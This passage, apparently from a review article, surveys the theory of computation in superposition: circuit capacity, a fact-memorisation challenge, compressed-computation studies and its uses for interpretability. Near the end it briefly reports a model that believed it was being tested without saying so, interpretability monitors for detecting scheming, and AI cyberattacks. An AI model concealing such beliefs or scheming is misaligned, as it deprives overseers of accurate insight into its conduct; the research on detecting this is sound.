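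The indicators of active circuits behaved as predicted in the early layers and became noisy only after the failure had spread. Overlap adds the same amount to both indicator neurons of an active circuit, so the error cancels when the circuit subtracts one from the other.

One way to make this network more stable is to store the on-indicators once, at the start, and copy them from layer to layer without recalculating them. The team decided against this because in a real network, earlier computations would often determine which circuits to use later. Another way is to add correction layers, like those of Hänni and colleagues, but these would restrict the vectors to a fixed list of directions. The team expects that such layers would let the circuits run much deeper, but doubts that many more circuits would fit.

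### From 62,500 circuits to 250

The leading term of the capacity formula, D²/d², gives 62,500 circuits for this network, 112 times as many as the team tried. Most of the difference comes from the rule that no two sets of six neurons may share more than one neuron. 250 neurons allow at most 2,075 such sets, which reduces the capacity by a factor of 30. The allocation method, which spaces neurons using prime numbers, produces only 557 sets, which accounts for the remaining factor of almost four.

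Even 557 circuits produced too much noise. One of the developers told a reader that the framework works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. That limits this network to 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each circuit had its own four neurons, so sharing neurons gains nothing at this size. The developer acknowledged that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

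Wider networks should do better. If the limit of 0.004 stayed the same, a network of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 circuits of width 4, ten times as many as would fit separately. But the theory implies that the limit falls as circuits become deeper, more numerous or more often active. Nobody has tested the construction at that width. The experiment is consistent with capacity growing in proportion to D², but the constant is only about 1/250.

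That constant is specific to this construction and isn't a limit on networks in general. If exactly one circuit is active, the error-free design in *Ping pong computation in superposition* would fit about 39,000 circuits of width 4 into 1,000 neurons. Unlike the rotation network, this design doesn't need to determine from noisy readings which circuit is active.

### Memorising random pairs

Language models can memorise a great many facts, which is puzzling if independent circuits take up so much room. The team that built the rotation network suggested two reasons. Looking up a fact may take only a layer or two, so errors don't build up much. Many facts also share an answer. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the two lookups can use the same neurons.

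To study this, the same researchers trained small networks to memorise made-up facts, and in July 2026 they turned the task into a public challenge. Each fact consists of two input tokens, arbitrary symbols that stand in for words, and one output label. The pairs and their labels are random, so the network can only memorise them. The challenge is to write down, without using gradient descent, weights that store as many facts as a trained network of the same size.

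The researchers first looked for the part of the network that memorises facts. They started with a one-layer transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons. They trained versions with every combination of parts switched on or off, and for each they searched for the largest number of facts that at least one of 11 training runs learned perfectly.

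The MLP mattered most and accounted for about half of the facts. Attention was unnecessary, since adding the two tokens' inputs together worked at least as well. A fixed, uniform attention pattern also beat a learned one. Learned attention can imitate uniform attention, so the difference must come from difficulties in training.

These counts therefore measure how many facts a network learns in training, which can be fewer than it can store. One combination of parts did almost as badly as a network with no MLP. After training, it stored at most 504 facts, but a reader of the challenge showed that it could store 672 perfectly with weights copied from a network without normalisation layers. Normalisation layers only rescale the activations, so they don't change which label has the highest score.

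For the challenge, the researchers simplified the network. Each token has one weight per neuron for the first position and another for the second. A neuron adds the two weights it receives and applies a ReLU, and the output weights turn the activations into a score for every label. This simple network and the full transformer stored similar numbers of facts. In both, the number of facts grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor for the size of the label list, as we would expect from counting bits.

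The challenge also requires fewer neurons than input tokens, because one more neuron than there are tokens is enough for perfect memorisation. In that solution, the first token switches off every neuron except its own and one that is always on. The second token then sets the activation of the first token's neuron to the label's number. If that activation is a, label c gets the score c·a − c²/2, which is highest for the label whose number is nearest to a. This stores every possible pair, but it looks nothing like a trained network because only two neurons are active per fact.

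### Writing the weights by hand

The researchers' own entry assigns each label a set of neurons that must all be inactive when that label is correct. These sets can overlap, but no two are the same. The output weights subtract the activations of a label's neurons from its score, so the correct label scores exactly 0. A wrong label gets a negative score if at least one of its neurons is active.

One neuron per label would not be enough. Suppose "red cat" and "blue dog" have label X, while "red dog" and "blue cat" have other labels. X's neuron must output 0 for the first two pairs, so the weights for "red" and "cat" add up to at most 0, and so do those for "blue" and "dog". All four weights then add up to at most 0, so "red dog" and "blue cat" can't both activate the neuron, and X would wrongly score 0 for at least one of them. A second neuron can activate for the pair the first one misses.

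When 90% accuracy was enough, the capacity of hand-coded and trained networks grew at the same rate, but the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts. When the networks had to get every fact right, that ratio increased with network size.

The researchers also tested a hybrid with hand-coded input weights and trained output weights. A fully trained network stored about 3.5 times as many facts as the hybrid at both standards. At 90% accuracy, training the output weights therefore raises capacity by a factor of about 2.8, and training the input weights as well raises it by a further factor of 3.5. A result that capacity is "of the order of the number of parameters" would describe all three networks equally well, although a hand-coded network needs about three times the width of a trained one to store as many facts.

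The hand-coded input weights are all 1, 0 or −1, whereas trained networks given the same number of facts have weights in three rough clusters, which spread out as the networks approach full capacity. Trained networks also seem to identify facts by which neurons are active, while the hand-coded ones use the inactive neurons. The factor of 9.7 applies to this first algorithm, not to hand-coding in general, because AI agents have since found hand-coded solutions that seem to match trained networks.

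### Better constructions for storing facts

Just before publishing the challenge, the researchers came across a more efficient method. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use neurons that multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate with randomly chosen weights. The neurons' outputs then depend linearly on the other input weights, so storing a list of facts means solving a system of linear equations that has an exact solution. In a preliminary adaptation to the challenge, this method beat both the hand-coded network and the hybrid but fell well short of training. The researchers kept their own algorithm because they thought gradient descent was very unlikely to find anything like the equation-solving method.

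Formulas can also make a construction look much worse than it is. The proved capacity of a 2024 construction is below the theoretical optimum by a factor of up to log¹¹F, where F is the number of facts. For a million facts and natural logarithms, that would be about 3.5 trillion. In experiments, the 2024 construction needed only 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best one in *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

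Garcia and colleagues also prove how clearly the correct answer wins. In their basic construction, with evenly spread inputs and outputs, its lead over the closest rival is at least

1 − C·√(F·ln F / N),

where N is the number of neurons times the dimension of the input and C is an unspecified constant. The measured leads followed this formula closely. To keep the lead positive, N has to exceed C²·F·ln F, so a constant of 3 instead of 1 would mean nine times as many weights. The growth rate is the best possible, but trained networks still store more facts with the same number of parameters.

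The size of the lead matters when the MLP is part of a larger network. Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLPs into a transformer whose attention block had to pick out the relevant token from among irrelevant ones. On its own, the MLP recalled every fact once all the leads were positive, but the full transformer became reliable only when they were well above zero, because attention passed on a slightly noisy version of the token. In the July challenge, a fact counts as stored however small its lead, so some of these facts might be lost in a network with noisy inputs.

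## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends partly on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Researchers discovered this by studying a network of 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 functions. Its success came from a quirk of its design, and a similar network shared its neurons among functions only after researchers changed the loss. The evidence that language models compute in superposition is still indirect.

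### 100 functions from 50 neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained the network to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. They thought networks trained on realistic tasks may often perform more computations than they have neurons, and they wanted a small example of this.

The input is a list of 100 features, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix first gives each feature a direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection adds the resulting vector to the output of the network's 50 neurons. This supplies the x, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x). The same matrix then turns the sum back into 100 outputs.

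The simplest solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The mean square of ReLU(x) is ½·∫₀¹x²dx = 1/6, so ignoring a feature produces a mean squared error of 1/6 whenever it is active. Averaged over all features, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and handled all 100 features about equally well.

Braun and colleagues suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two. Their method found a part of the weights for each of the 100 functions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents a later method, tested it on the same network and again assumed that the network shared neurons between functions.

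### An accidental advantage

In June 2025, Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03. The residual connection therefore returns each feature together with a little of the other 99, and the neurons have to correct this too. If x now stands for the whole list of features, their real target is

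ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

The correction makes the baseline easier to beat. When an input has one active feature and that feature is positive, the target multiplies the input by I + M, where I is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. Fifty neurons can reproduce this in only 50 of the 100 possible directions. Without mixing, all directions matter equally, so the network loses half of the target whichever 50 it covers. With overlaps of 0.03, I + M stretches some directions by a factor of up to about 1.6 and shrinks others to about 0.4 of their original size. The neurons can cover the stretched directions and lose much less than half of the target.

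Suppose that M is symmetric but otherwise random, with entries of typical size σ, and that the neurons stay off for negative features. The smallest possible loss is then about

1/12 − 1.4σ + 25σ².

It is lowest at σ ≈ 0.028, where it equals 0.063. Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with σ between 0 and 0.08. The loss fell almost linearly at first, reached its minimum near σ = 0.03 and then rose. The trained neurons also worked mostly within the 50 directions that the mixing matrix stretches.

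When the team removed the mixing, no network beat the baseline on sparse inputs. The team also tested whether mixing only helps training find a good solution, which would then work without it. They trained a network with mixing, then continued training it without mixing, and the loss went straight back to the baseline. Weights calculated from the mixing matrix alone also beat the baseline, though by less than the trained network did.

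Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single training runs and have no error bars. However, the central result held up in later experiments with ten runs, where networks trained on squared error without mixing again ignored half of the features.

The team also found a reason for the weak dependence on sparsity. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at its own training sparsity, where two solutions can beat the baseline. Networks trained with up to about 5% of features active spread each feature over several neurons. Those trained with 20% or more active gave half the features one neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant offset.

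### Why the exponent matters

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the original work, suggested a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim tried one in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, posted in July 2026. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the 50 neurons to minimise the fourth power of the error. On average, two of the 100 features were active.

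The effect of the exponent is easiest to see with two features and one neuron. Suppose that one feature is active, with value 1. If the neuron serves only the first feature, the error is 0 when that feature is active and 1 when the other one is, so the average cost is ½ for any exponent. If the neuron serves both, it can send ½ to each output. One output is then ½ too low and the other ½ too high. With exponent q, this costs

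2·(½)^q = 2^(1−q),

which is ½ for q = 2 and ⅛ for q = 4. Sharing is cheaper exactly when q is greater than 2.

The experimental results fit this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly a network handled the 100 features by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the networks trained with the higher exponents handled all features almost equally well. The two-feature example doesn't explain why squared error led to ignored features every time, because its two solutions tie at q = 2.

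With 50 neurons, a network can spread its errors over many outputs. If an active feature of value 1 produces an output of c, the typical error on the other 99 outputs is at least c/√99, or about a tenth of c, however well the weights are chosen. In the trained network c is about 0.81, so the correct output is 0.19 too low and the other outputs are typically off by at least 0.08. The squares of these errors add up to about 0.67, which is worse than the ½ that results from ignoring half of the features, but their fourth powers add up to only about 0.005. The outputs are too low because reducing c makes one output less accurate but shrinks the errors on the other 99.

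The measured advantage was smaller than this idealised advantage but still large. Ignoring half of the features gave 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss, or 26 times with the best constant offset for the ignored features. A random network had 56 times the trained network's loss.

Networks trained to minimise squared error can still share neurons, as the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Those networks had a final ReLU, which the 50-neuron network lacks. A final ReLU can remove negative interference from the outputs, so it probably reduced the error that sharing caused.

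### A code of five to seven neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how their network computes the 100 functions. Each feature connects to five to seven neurons with large positive weights (about 0.34) and to the others with slightly negative weights (about −0.02). Each neuron receives large positive weights from ten to twelve features. When a feature is positive, it activates its own set of neurons, and the output weights map that set back to the feature.

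The researchers confirmed by intervention that the set of neurons determines which output is largest. They moved the activations that one feature produces onto the neurons of another feature with an equally large set. The second feature's output was then always the largest.

The output weights mostly undo the input weights. Replacing them with a scaled pseudoinverse, the matrix that best reverses the input weights, raised the loss by only 15%. Once we know which neurons belong to each feature, three numbers describe the network fairly well: the large input weight, the small input weight and the scale of the outputs. A network built from these three numbers had 13% more loss than the trained one. Hand-designed sets of five neurons did equally well if the sets overlapped little and each neuron was used for the same number of features. Random sets of five gave 90% more loss.

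Some details remain unexplained. The large weights aren't all equal, and making them equal makes the network perform worse. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

The pattern resembles the random wiring that Hänni and colleagues use for universal AND, but the task is simpler because each output depends on one feature instead of two. The network also has only one layer, so its errors don't affect later layers. In a larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but the researchers didn't check whether the same kind of code produced them.

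Shi and colleagues note that Heimersheim co-authored all three studies behind the claim, its refutation and its replacement. Independent replications would make the result more secure.

### Networks trained on ANDs

Newgas trained networks on universal AND itself. He usually used 100 features, with three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. Most pairs have no active feature, so he weighted the loss to give equal influence to pairs with zero, one and two active features.

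The networks didn't learn the sparse wiring of Hänni and colleagues' Theorem 1. Every neuron had a sizeable weight from every feature, and these weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Both weights are positive in class A and both are negative in class C. In class B₁ only the first is positive, and in class B₂ only the second. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the activations are:

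| Active features | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. The signs follow the same rule as for untrained layers, and averaging over the many neurons in each class again reduces the noise from other active features.

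The trained networks differ less from Theorem 1's construction than they seem to, because the construction wouldn't be sparse at this size either. Its connection probability, log²m/√D, is about 0.67 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons. The clearer difference is that the trained networks have negative weights where the construction has zeros.

Newgas found dense weights even in networks with 5,000 or 10,000 neurons, where every AND could have had its own neuron. He attributes this partly to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation over many neurons. With ten or more active features, training often ended in worse solutions, especially in narrow networks. In one of these solutions, the network outputs 0.4 times the number of active features in the pair.

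Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for shared codes in the signs of trained weights. In their introductory example, a network with 16 neurons receives 16 inputs, grouped into eight pairs, and has to report whether both inputs of any pair are on. The two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights to the neurons with positive output weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for instance, both had positive weights to the same six neurons. Within a pair, the weights to neurons with negative output weights tended to have opposite signs, so these neurons detected one input without its partner.

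This pattern was regular enough that Adler and colleagues could recover nearly all the pairs in networks that had learned the task well, by matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size. The sharing wasn't necessary, since 16 neurons are enough to compute eight ANDs separately. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to reach an overlapping code because overlapping codes outnumber separate ones.

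In a harder test, the networks had 32 inputs, and each AND combined four of them. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 neurons with positive weights from all four inputs and a positive output weight, compared with about two if the signs were random. Each AND had fewer such neurons as the number of ANDs grew, and the networks began making errors once the average fell below about two. By then there were roughly as many ANDs as neurons, so Adler and colleagues say that these networks don't really achieve superposition.

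They explain the limit by counting positive weights. About half of the neurons have positive output weights, about half of the input weights to those neurons are positive, and each AND needs four positive weights in each neuron that computes it. With m inputs and D neurons, m′ ANDs can therefore have about Dm/(16m′) neurons each. At two neurons per AND, m′ = Dm/32, which equals D only because m is 32. By the same estimate, a network with more inputs could learn more ANDs than it has neurons, but the experiments didn't vary the number of inputs.

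### Signs of error correction in language models

Hänni and colleagues' deep networks need layers that remove interference and keep the features. If language models contain something similar, changing their activations in the direction of a real feature should affect later layers more than changing them in other directions.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated a model's activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured how far the activations near the output moved. Small rotations had little effect. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold.

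Their main candidates for features were 33 directions such as gender, tense, French and Python. To find the direction for gender, for example, they averaged the differences in activations between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. Let a and b be the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions, scaled so that either one alone reaches the threshold at 1. The mixtures that just reach the threshold lie close to a curve

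aⁿ + bⁿ = 1.

For n = 2 the curve is a circle, so only the total size of the disturbance matters. For larger n, an equal mixture of two directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/n) times as large as a disturbance along one direction to reach the curve. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B model.

| Directions | Mean n | 95% interval | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
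| Active features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions with the largest effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

The differences between unrelated prompts are the most informative control, because they come from real activations in the same way as the main candidates but don't correspond to a concept. For the main candidates, the mean n stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in all six models and under every change to the method. When the researchers gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, n fell to about 2.

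The effect is consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think it would be larger for the models' true features, which their candidates only approximate. They checked this on a hand-built network in which 1,024 neurons remove noise from 4 to 16 times as many known features. In that network, n was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose overlap with them was about 0.8.

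Even a clear preference for certain directions would not prove that language models compute in superposition. The models may have learned to be generally robust to small disturbances, or may push unusual activations back towards typical ones. A network that only stores features in superposition would also benefit from removing interference. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest n and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high n alone doesn't identify a feature.

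Memorised facts give another reason to expect computation in superposition. To recall what Michael Jordan is famous for, a model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", which is an AND operation. If the model stores more such facts than it has neurons, and each fact needs its own AND, the facts have to share neurons.

A preliminary observation by Bushnaq, however, suggests that GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 37,000 neurons, does not have many more circuit parts than neurons. If so, the model may compute little in superposition, even if it stores many features. Any such count could be too low if the method misses parts or merges several into one.

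### Readable features and used features

Researchers often look for features with a probe, a read-off vector that they fit to examples. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a text is both in French and a contract. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Even random layers make the ANDs of all pairs of features readable, so such a probe could succeed without any later layer using the combination.

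The same applies to functions that seem to have no use. Earlier work found that probes on language models can often read the exclusive-or of two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Newgas shows that his four classes of neurons make this possible without training for it, because (20/3)·(B₁ + B₂ − 2C) equals the exclusive-or in all four rows of his table.

To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and check that the output changes accordingly. The swap test did this for the 50-neuron network. For an AND in a language model, the researcher would have to change the reading of the AND without changing the readings of its two inputs, then check whether the model behaves as if only the AND had changed.

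### Why no theorem covers training

No one has yet proved that training finds the constructions. The existing proofs show that a randomly drawn wiring very probably works. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the average loss. A proof would have to follow these changes and show that they don't end in a worse solution, such as ignoring half of the features. It would also have to account for the loss, since the 50-neuron network learns different solutions for loss exponents of 2 and 4.

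There is a partial guarantee for networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while only the read-offs train. Minimising squared error is then a least-squares problem, in which gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Hänni and colleagues prove that good read-offs exist for random layers, so with enough examples training will find read-offs whose average squared error is about as low or lower. The guarantee doesn't cover networks that also train their first layer, including those in which the codes of five to seven neurons arose.

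## What is the theory good for?

The people who develop the theory want to break trained networks into parts they can understand, and they hope that a correct model of shared neurons will help. So far, the theory's main practical use has been to build small networks for testing other research methods. None of the safety tools discussed below relies on its constructions or capacity bounds. In November 2026, one of the theory's developers wrote that superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice.

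### How the theory could help

Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders, which lose a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates the loss by replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq adds that an autoencoder could miss half or more of the features while the prediction error rose only slightly.

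Even correctly extracted features can appear to have connections that the network doesn't use. In the example with red, green and blue stored in two neurons, multiplying out the weights gives a connection of −½ from red to green, although nothing computes green from red. Researchers at Anthropic call these spurious connections interference weights and have used toy models to reproduce patterns they had seen in a small language model. A theory that predicts the size of interference could help separate such connections from real ones.

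The theory can also supply test networks for parameter decomposition. Nobody knows how to split up a language model's weights correctly, so a plausible result is hard to check. Braun and colleagues therefore tried their method on the 50-neuron network, and it returned one part for each of the 100 functions, as expected. Other researchers later found that the network's low loss came from an accidental mixing of its inputs. The decomposition had not exposed this mixing, so the test was less informative than it seemed.

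Hand-coded weights avoid this problem because their author knows what they do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a hand-coded network to help explain why they found only weak signs of error correction in language models.

Researchers can use capacity bounds to estimate roughly the maximum number of parts a decomposition could find. If a method finds far more independent circuits than the network's weights could specify, it has probably split single circuits into several. The bounds can't be used to check whether a method has missed circuits, because they are only upper limits.

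The theory also suggests what the parts should look like. One of its developers expects a layer's input weights to be sums of parts from many circuits, but mostly doesn't expect this of its output weights, because writing back each circuit's result separately would add too much noise. Overlooking this noise led to the faulty construction in Apollo Research's original post.

### Why it may not apply to language models

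Most of the theorems concern yes-or-no features in very large networks and leave constants unspecified. The rotation circuits handle continuous values, but at 1,000 neurons, sharing neurons gained nothing. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth function. That function rarely outputs exactly zero, but the circuit constructions require inactive neurons to stay at zero. Gating could make other computations easier, since multiplying two yes-or-no features gives their AND directly.

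Linsefors (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors helped develop the circuit constructions but now expects language models to use something like superposition only in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The need for compression is greatest there. In GPT-2 Small, for example, about 37,000 neurons read from and add to a residual stream with only 768 coordinates.

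Linsefors thinks that sharing the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than sharing saved. Linsefors also notes that a parameter decomposition of a language model yielded fewer active parts in its neuron layers than there were neurons. These arguments apply even to networks close to full capacity. The interference argument comes partly from the theory itself, so if Linsefors is right, the theory would be useful mainly for explaining why networks don't share neurons.

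Others argue that individual neurons are already understandable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata revisits the evidence that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. In one famous case, an image model appeared to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

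Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. If this is right, researchers can study the network directly without first separating its features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the 50-neuron network, by contrast, each neuron serves ten to twelve unrelated functions and writes to all of their outputs whenever it is on. Shone and Dunlap did find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

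Cammarata's essay received mixed responses. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

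Goodfire followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In one test, keeping just the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

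These fractions matter because sharing neurons helps only if few are in use at once. In the circuit construction, S network neurons represent each circuit neuron. Counting the pairs of neurons that circuits may occupy shows that sharing saves space only if the fraction in use stays below about z/S. S must be several times z, and with S = 4z the limit is 25%. If the neurons a model needs are the ones its active circuits use, even the largest Gemma 3 model would gain little from this construction.

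The theory's reliance on linear read-offs is also open to question. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Under a simple linear picture, adding more of the vector should produce more of the same effect. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well, and the experiments concern interventions, so they don't show that fixed read-offs fail on ordinary inputs. But they make it risky to assume that every direction that steers a model is a feature.

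### Do any deployed safety tools use it?

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on its interpretability tools for translating a model's activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The method requires no assumption about how computation is distributed across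 neurons.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are closer to counterexamples. Engineers can use the theory to estimate how much interference a probe's readings will contain, but they can measure the probe's accuracy without it. Sparse autoencoders owe much of their popularity to the idea that networks store features in superposition, rather than to the idea that they compute in it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also used the neurons to help show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it.

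### Storing, removing or finding facts

A reader commenting on the July 2026 memorisation challenge asked what researchers would use the correct mathematics for how a layer stores facts to do. The reader raised three possible aims: inserting new facts, deleting old ones cleanly, or finding the facts in a layer that also does other things.

One of the challenge's authors answered that all three would be ideal but that finding facts mattered most. Much of what a language model's weights contain may be memorised text, so knowing how such text is usually encoded might explain a lot of structure that researchers can't currently interpret.

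Another reader thought the challenge was a needlessly hard way to reach this goal, because finding structure in a trained network is easier than inventing it from scratch. This objection has some merit, since a hand-coded network could store as many facts as a trained one in a completely different way. The researchers have since had AI agents look for hand-coded solutions whose weights and activation patterns also resemble the trained ones. The first reader suggested also checking whether the hand-coded facts survive noise as well as trained ones do, and whether the solution allows researchers to edit facts in the original network.

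### Safety conclusions from shallow circuits

In March 2026, an essay on the forum LessWrong drew much bolder conclusions from the theory. It described language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits, which the network computes in superposition and can chain together. This description was meant to explain why current models are so capable but don't relentlessly pursue goals. On this view, each circuit can do only a short computation because one pass through the network has limited depth, and ordinary safety training can strengthen or remove circuits individually.

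The author guessed that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them, but called this guess extremely speculative. Counting bits gives a much lower limit. Specifying an AND of two features out of a million takes about 39 bits, so a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most about 410 billion arbitrary ANDs, and fewer circuits if they are more complex.

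The safety argument still fails with this smaller number, because 410 billion circuits form about 8 × 10²² pairs. One reader compared the circuits to logic gates, which can make up almost any program, and doubted that aligning them one by one would lead to good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Another asked what it could even mean for a circuit that adds numbers or looks up a fact to be aligned.

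Readers also disputed the claim that a language model can pass only about ten bits from one step to the next, through the word it has just produced. The model can also attend to internal activations from earlier positions, which carry far more information. The author conceded that the conclusions were much more speculative than the model behind them, and acknowledged in the essay that long written reasoning complicates the argument. Capacity bounds limit how many functions a network can hold, but they don't show which functions it learns in training or what those functions do in combination.

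### What the large teams want

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test directly. In a companion post, Google DeepMind explained that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so the team chose goals that don't require complete explanations.

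One goal is to determine whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused. The team compares this to gathering evidence about a specific incident, which is easier than proving a model is safe in general. The team also wants monitors that take little compute, tools for comparing a model before and after training, and AI agents that do interpretability research.

The team considers research on models that reason in writing especially neglected. Most mechanistic interpretability research, like the theory of computation in superposition, deals with a single pass through the network, but these models make thousands of passes and choose each word partly at random.

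Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms inside networks fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team also needs to explain specific incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

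Researchers who still want a full account of the weights reply that these tools leave the basic mechanisms unexplained. According to the memorisation challenge, earlier work has located facts in particular layers and even edited them, but hasn't explained weight by weight how real models store them. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers first need a clearer idea of what a circuit is, because what look like implementation details are the real source of confusion. Cammarata shares the ambition but hopes to achieve it by studying neurons directly.

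The choice depends partly on what kind of assurance people want. Evidence from activations can show that a model acted deceptively in a particular case. To rule out a harmful mechanism that no test has triggered, researchers would also have to account for the rest of the network. They might learn how from hand-coded networks, but so far these only memorise random pairs or rotate vectors.

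## Who produces the theory, and who pays for it?

About a dozen people have produced most of the theory of computation in superposition. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, lists just ten from January 2024 to July 2026. Reading all ten takes three hours, by the site's estimates. Only one of the main works has a known outside funder.

### The main works and their authors

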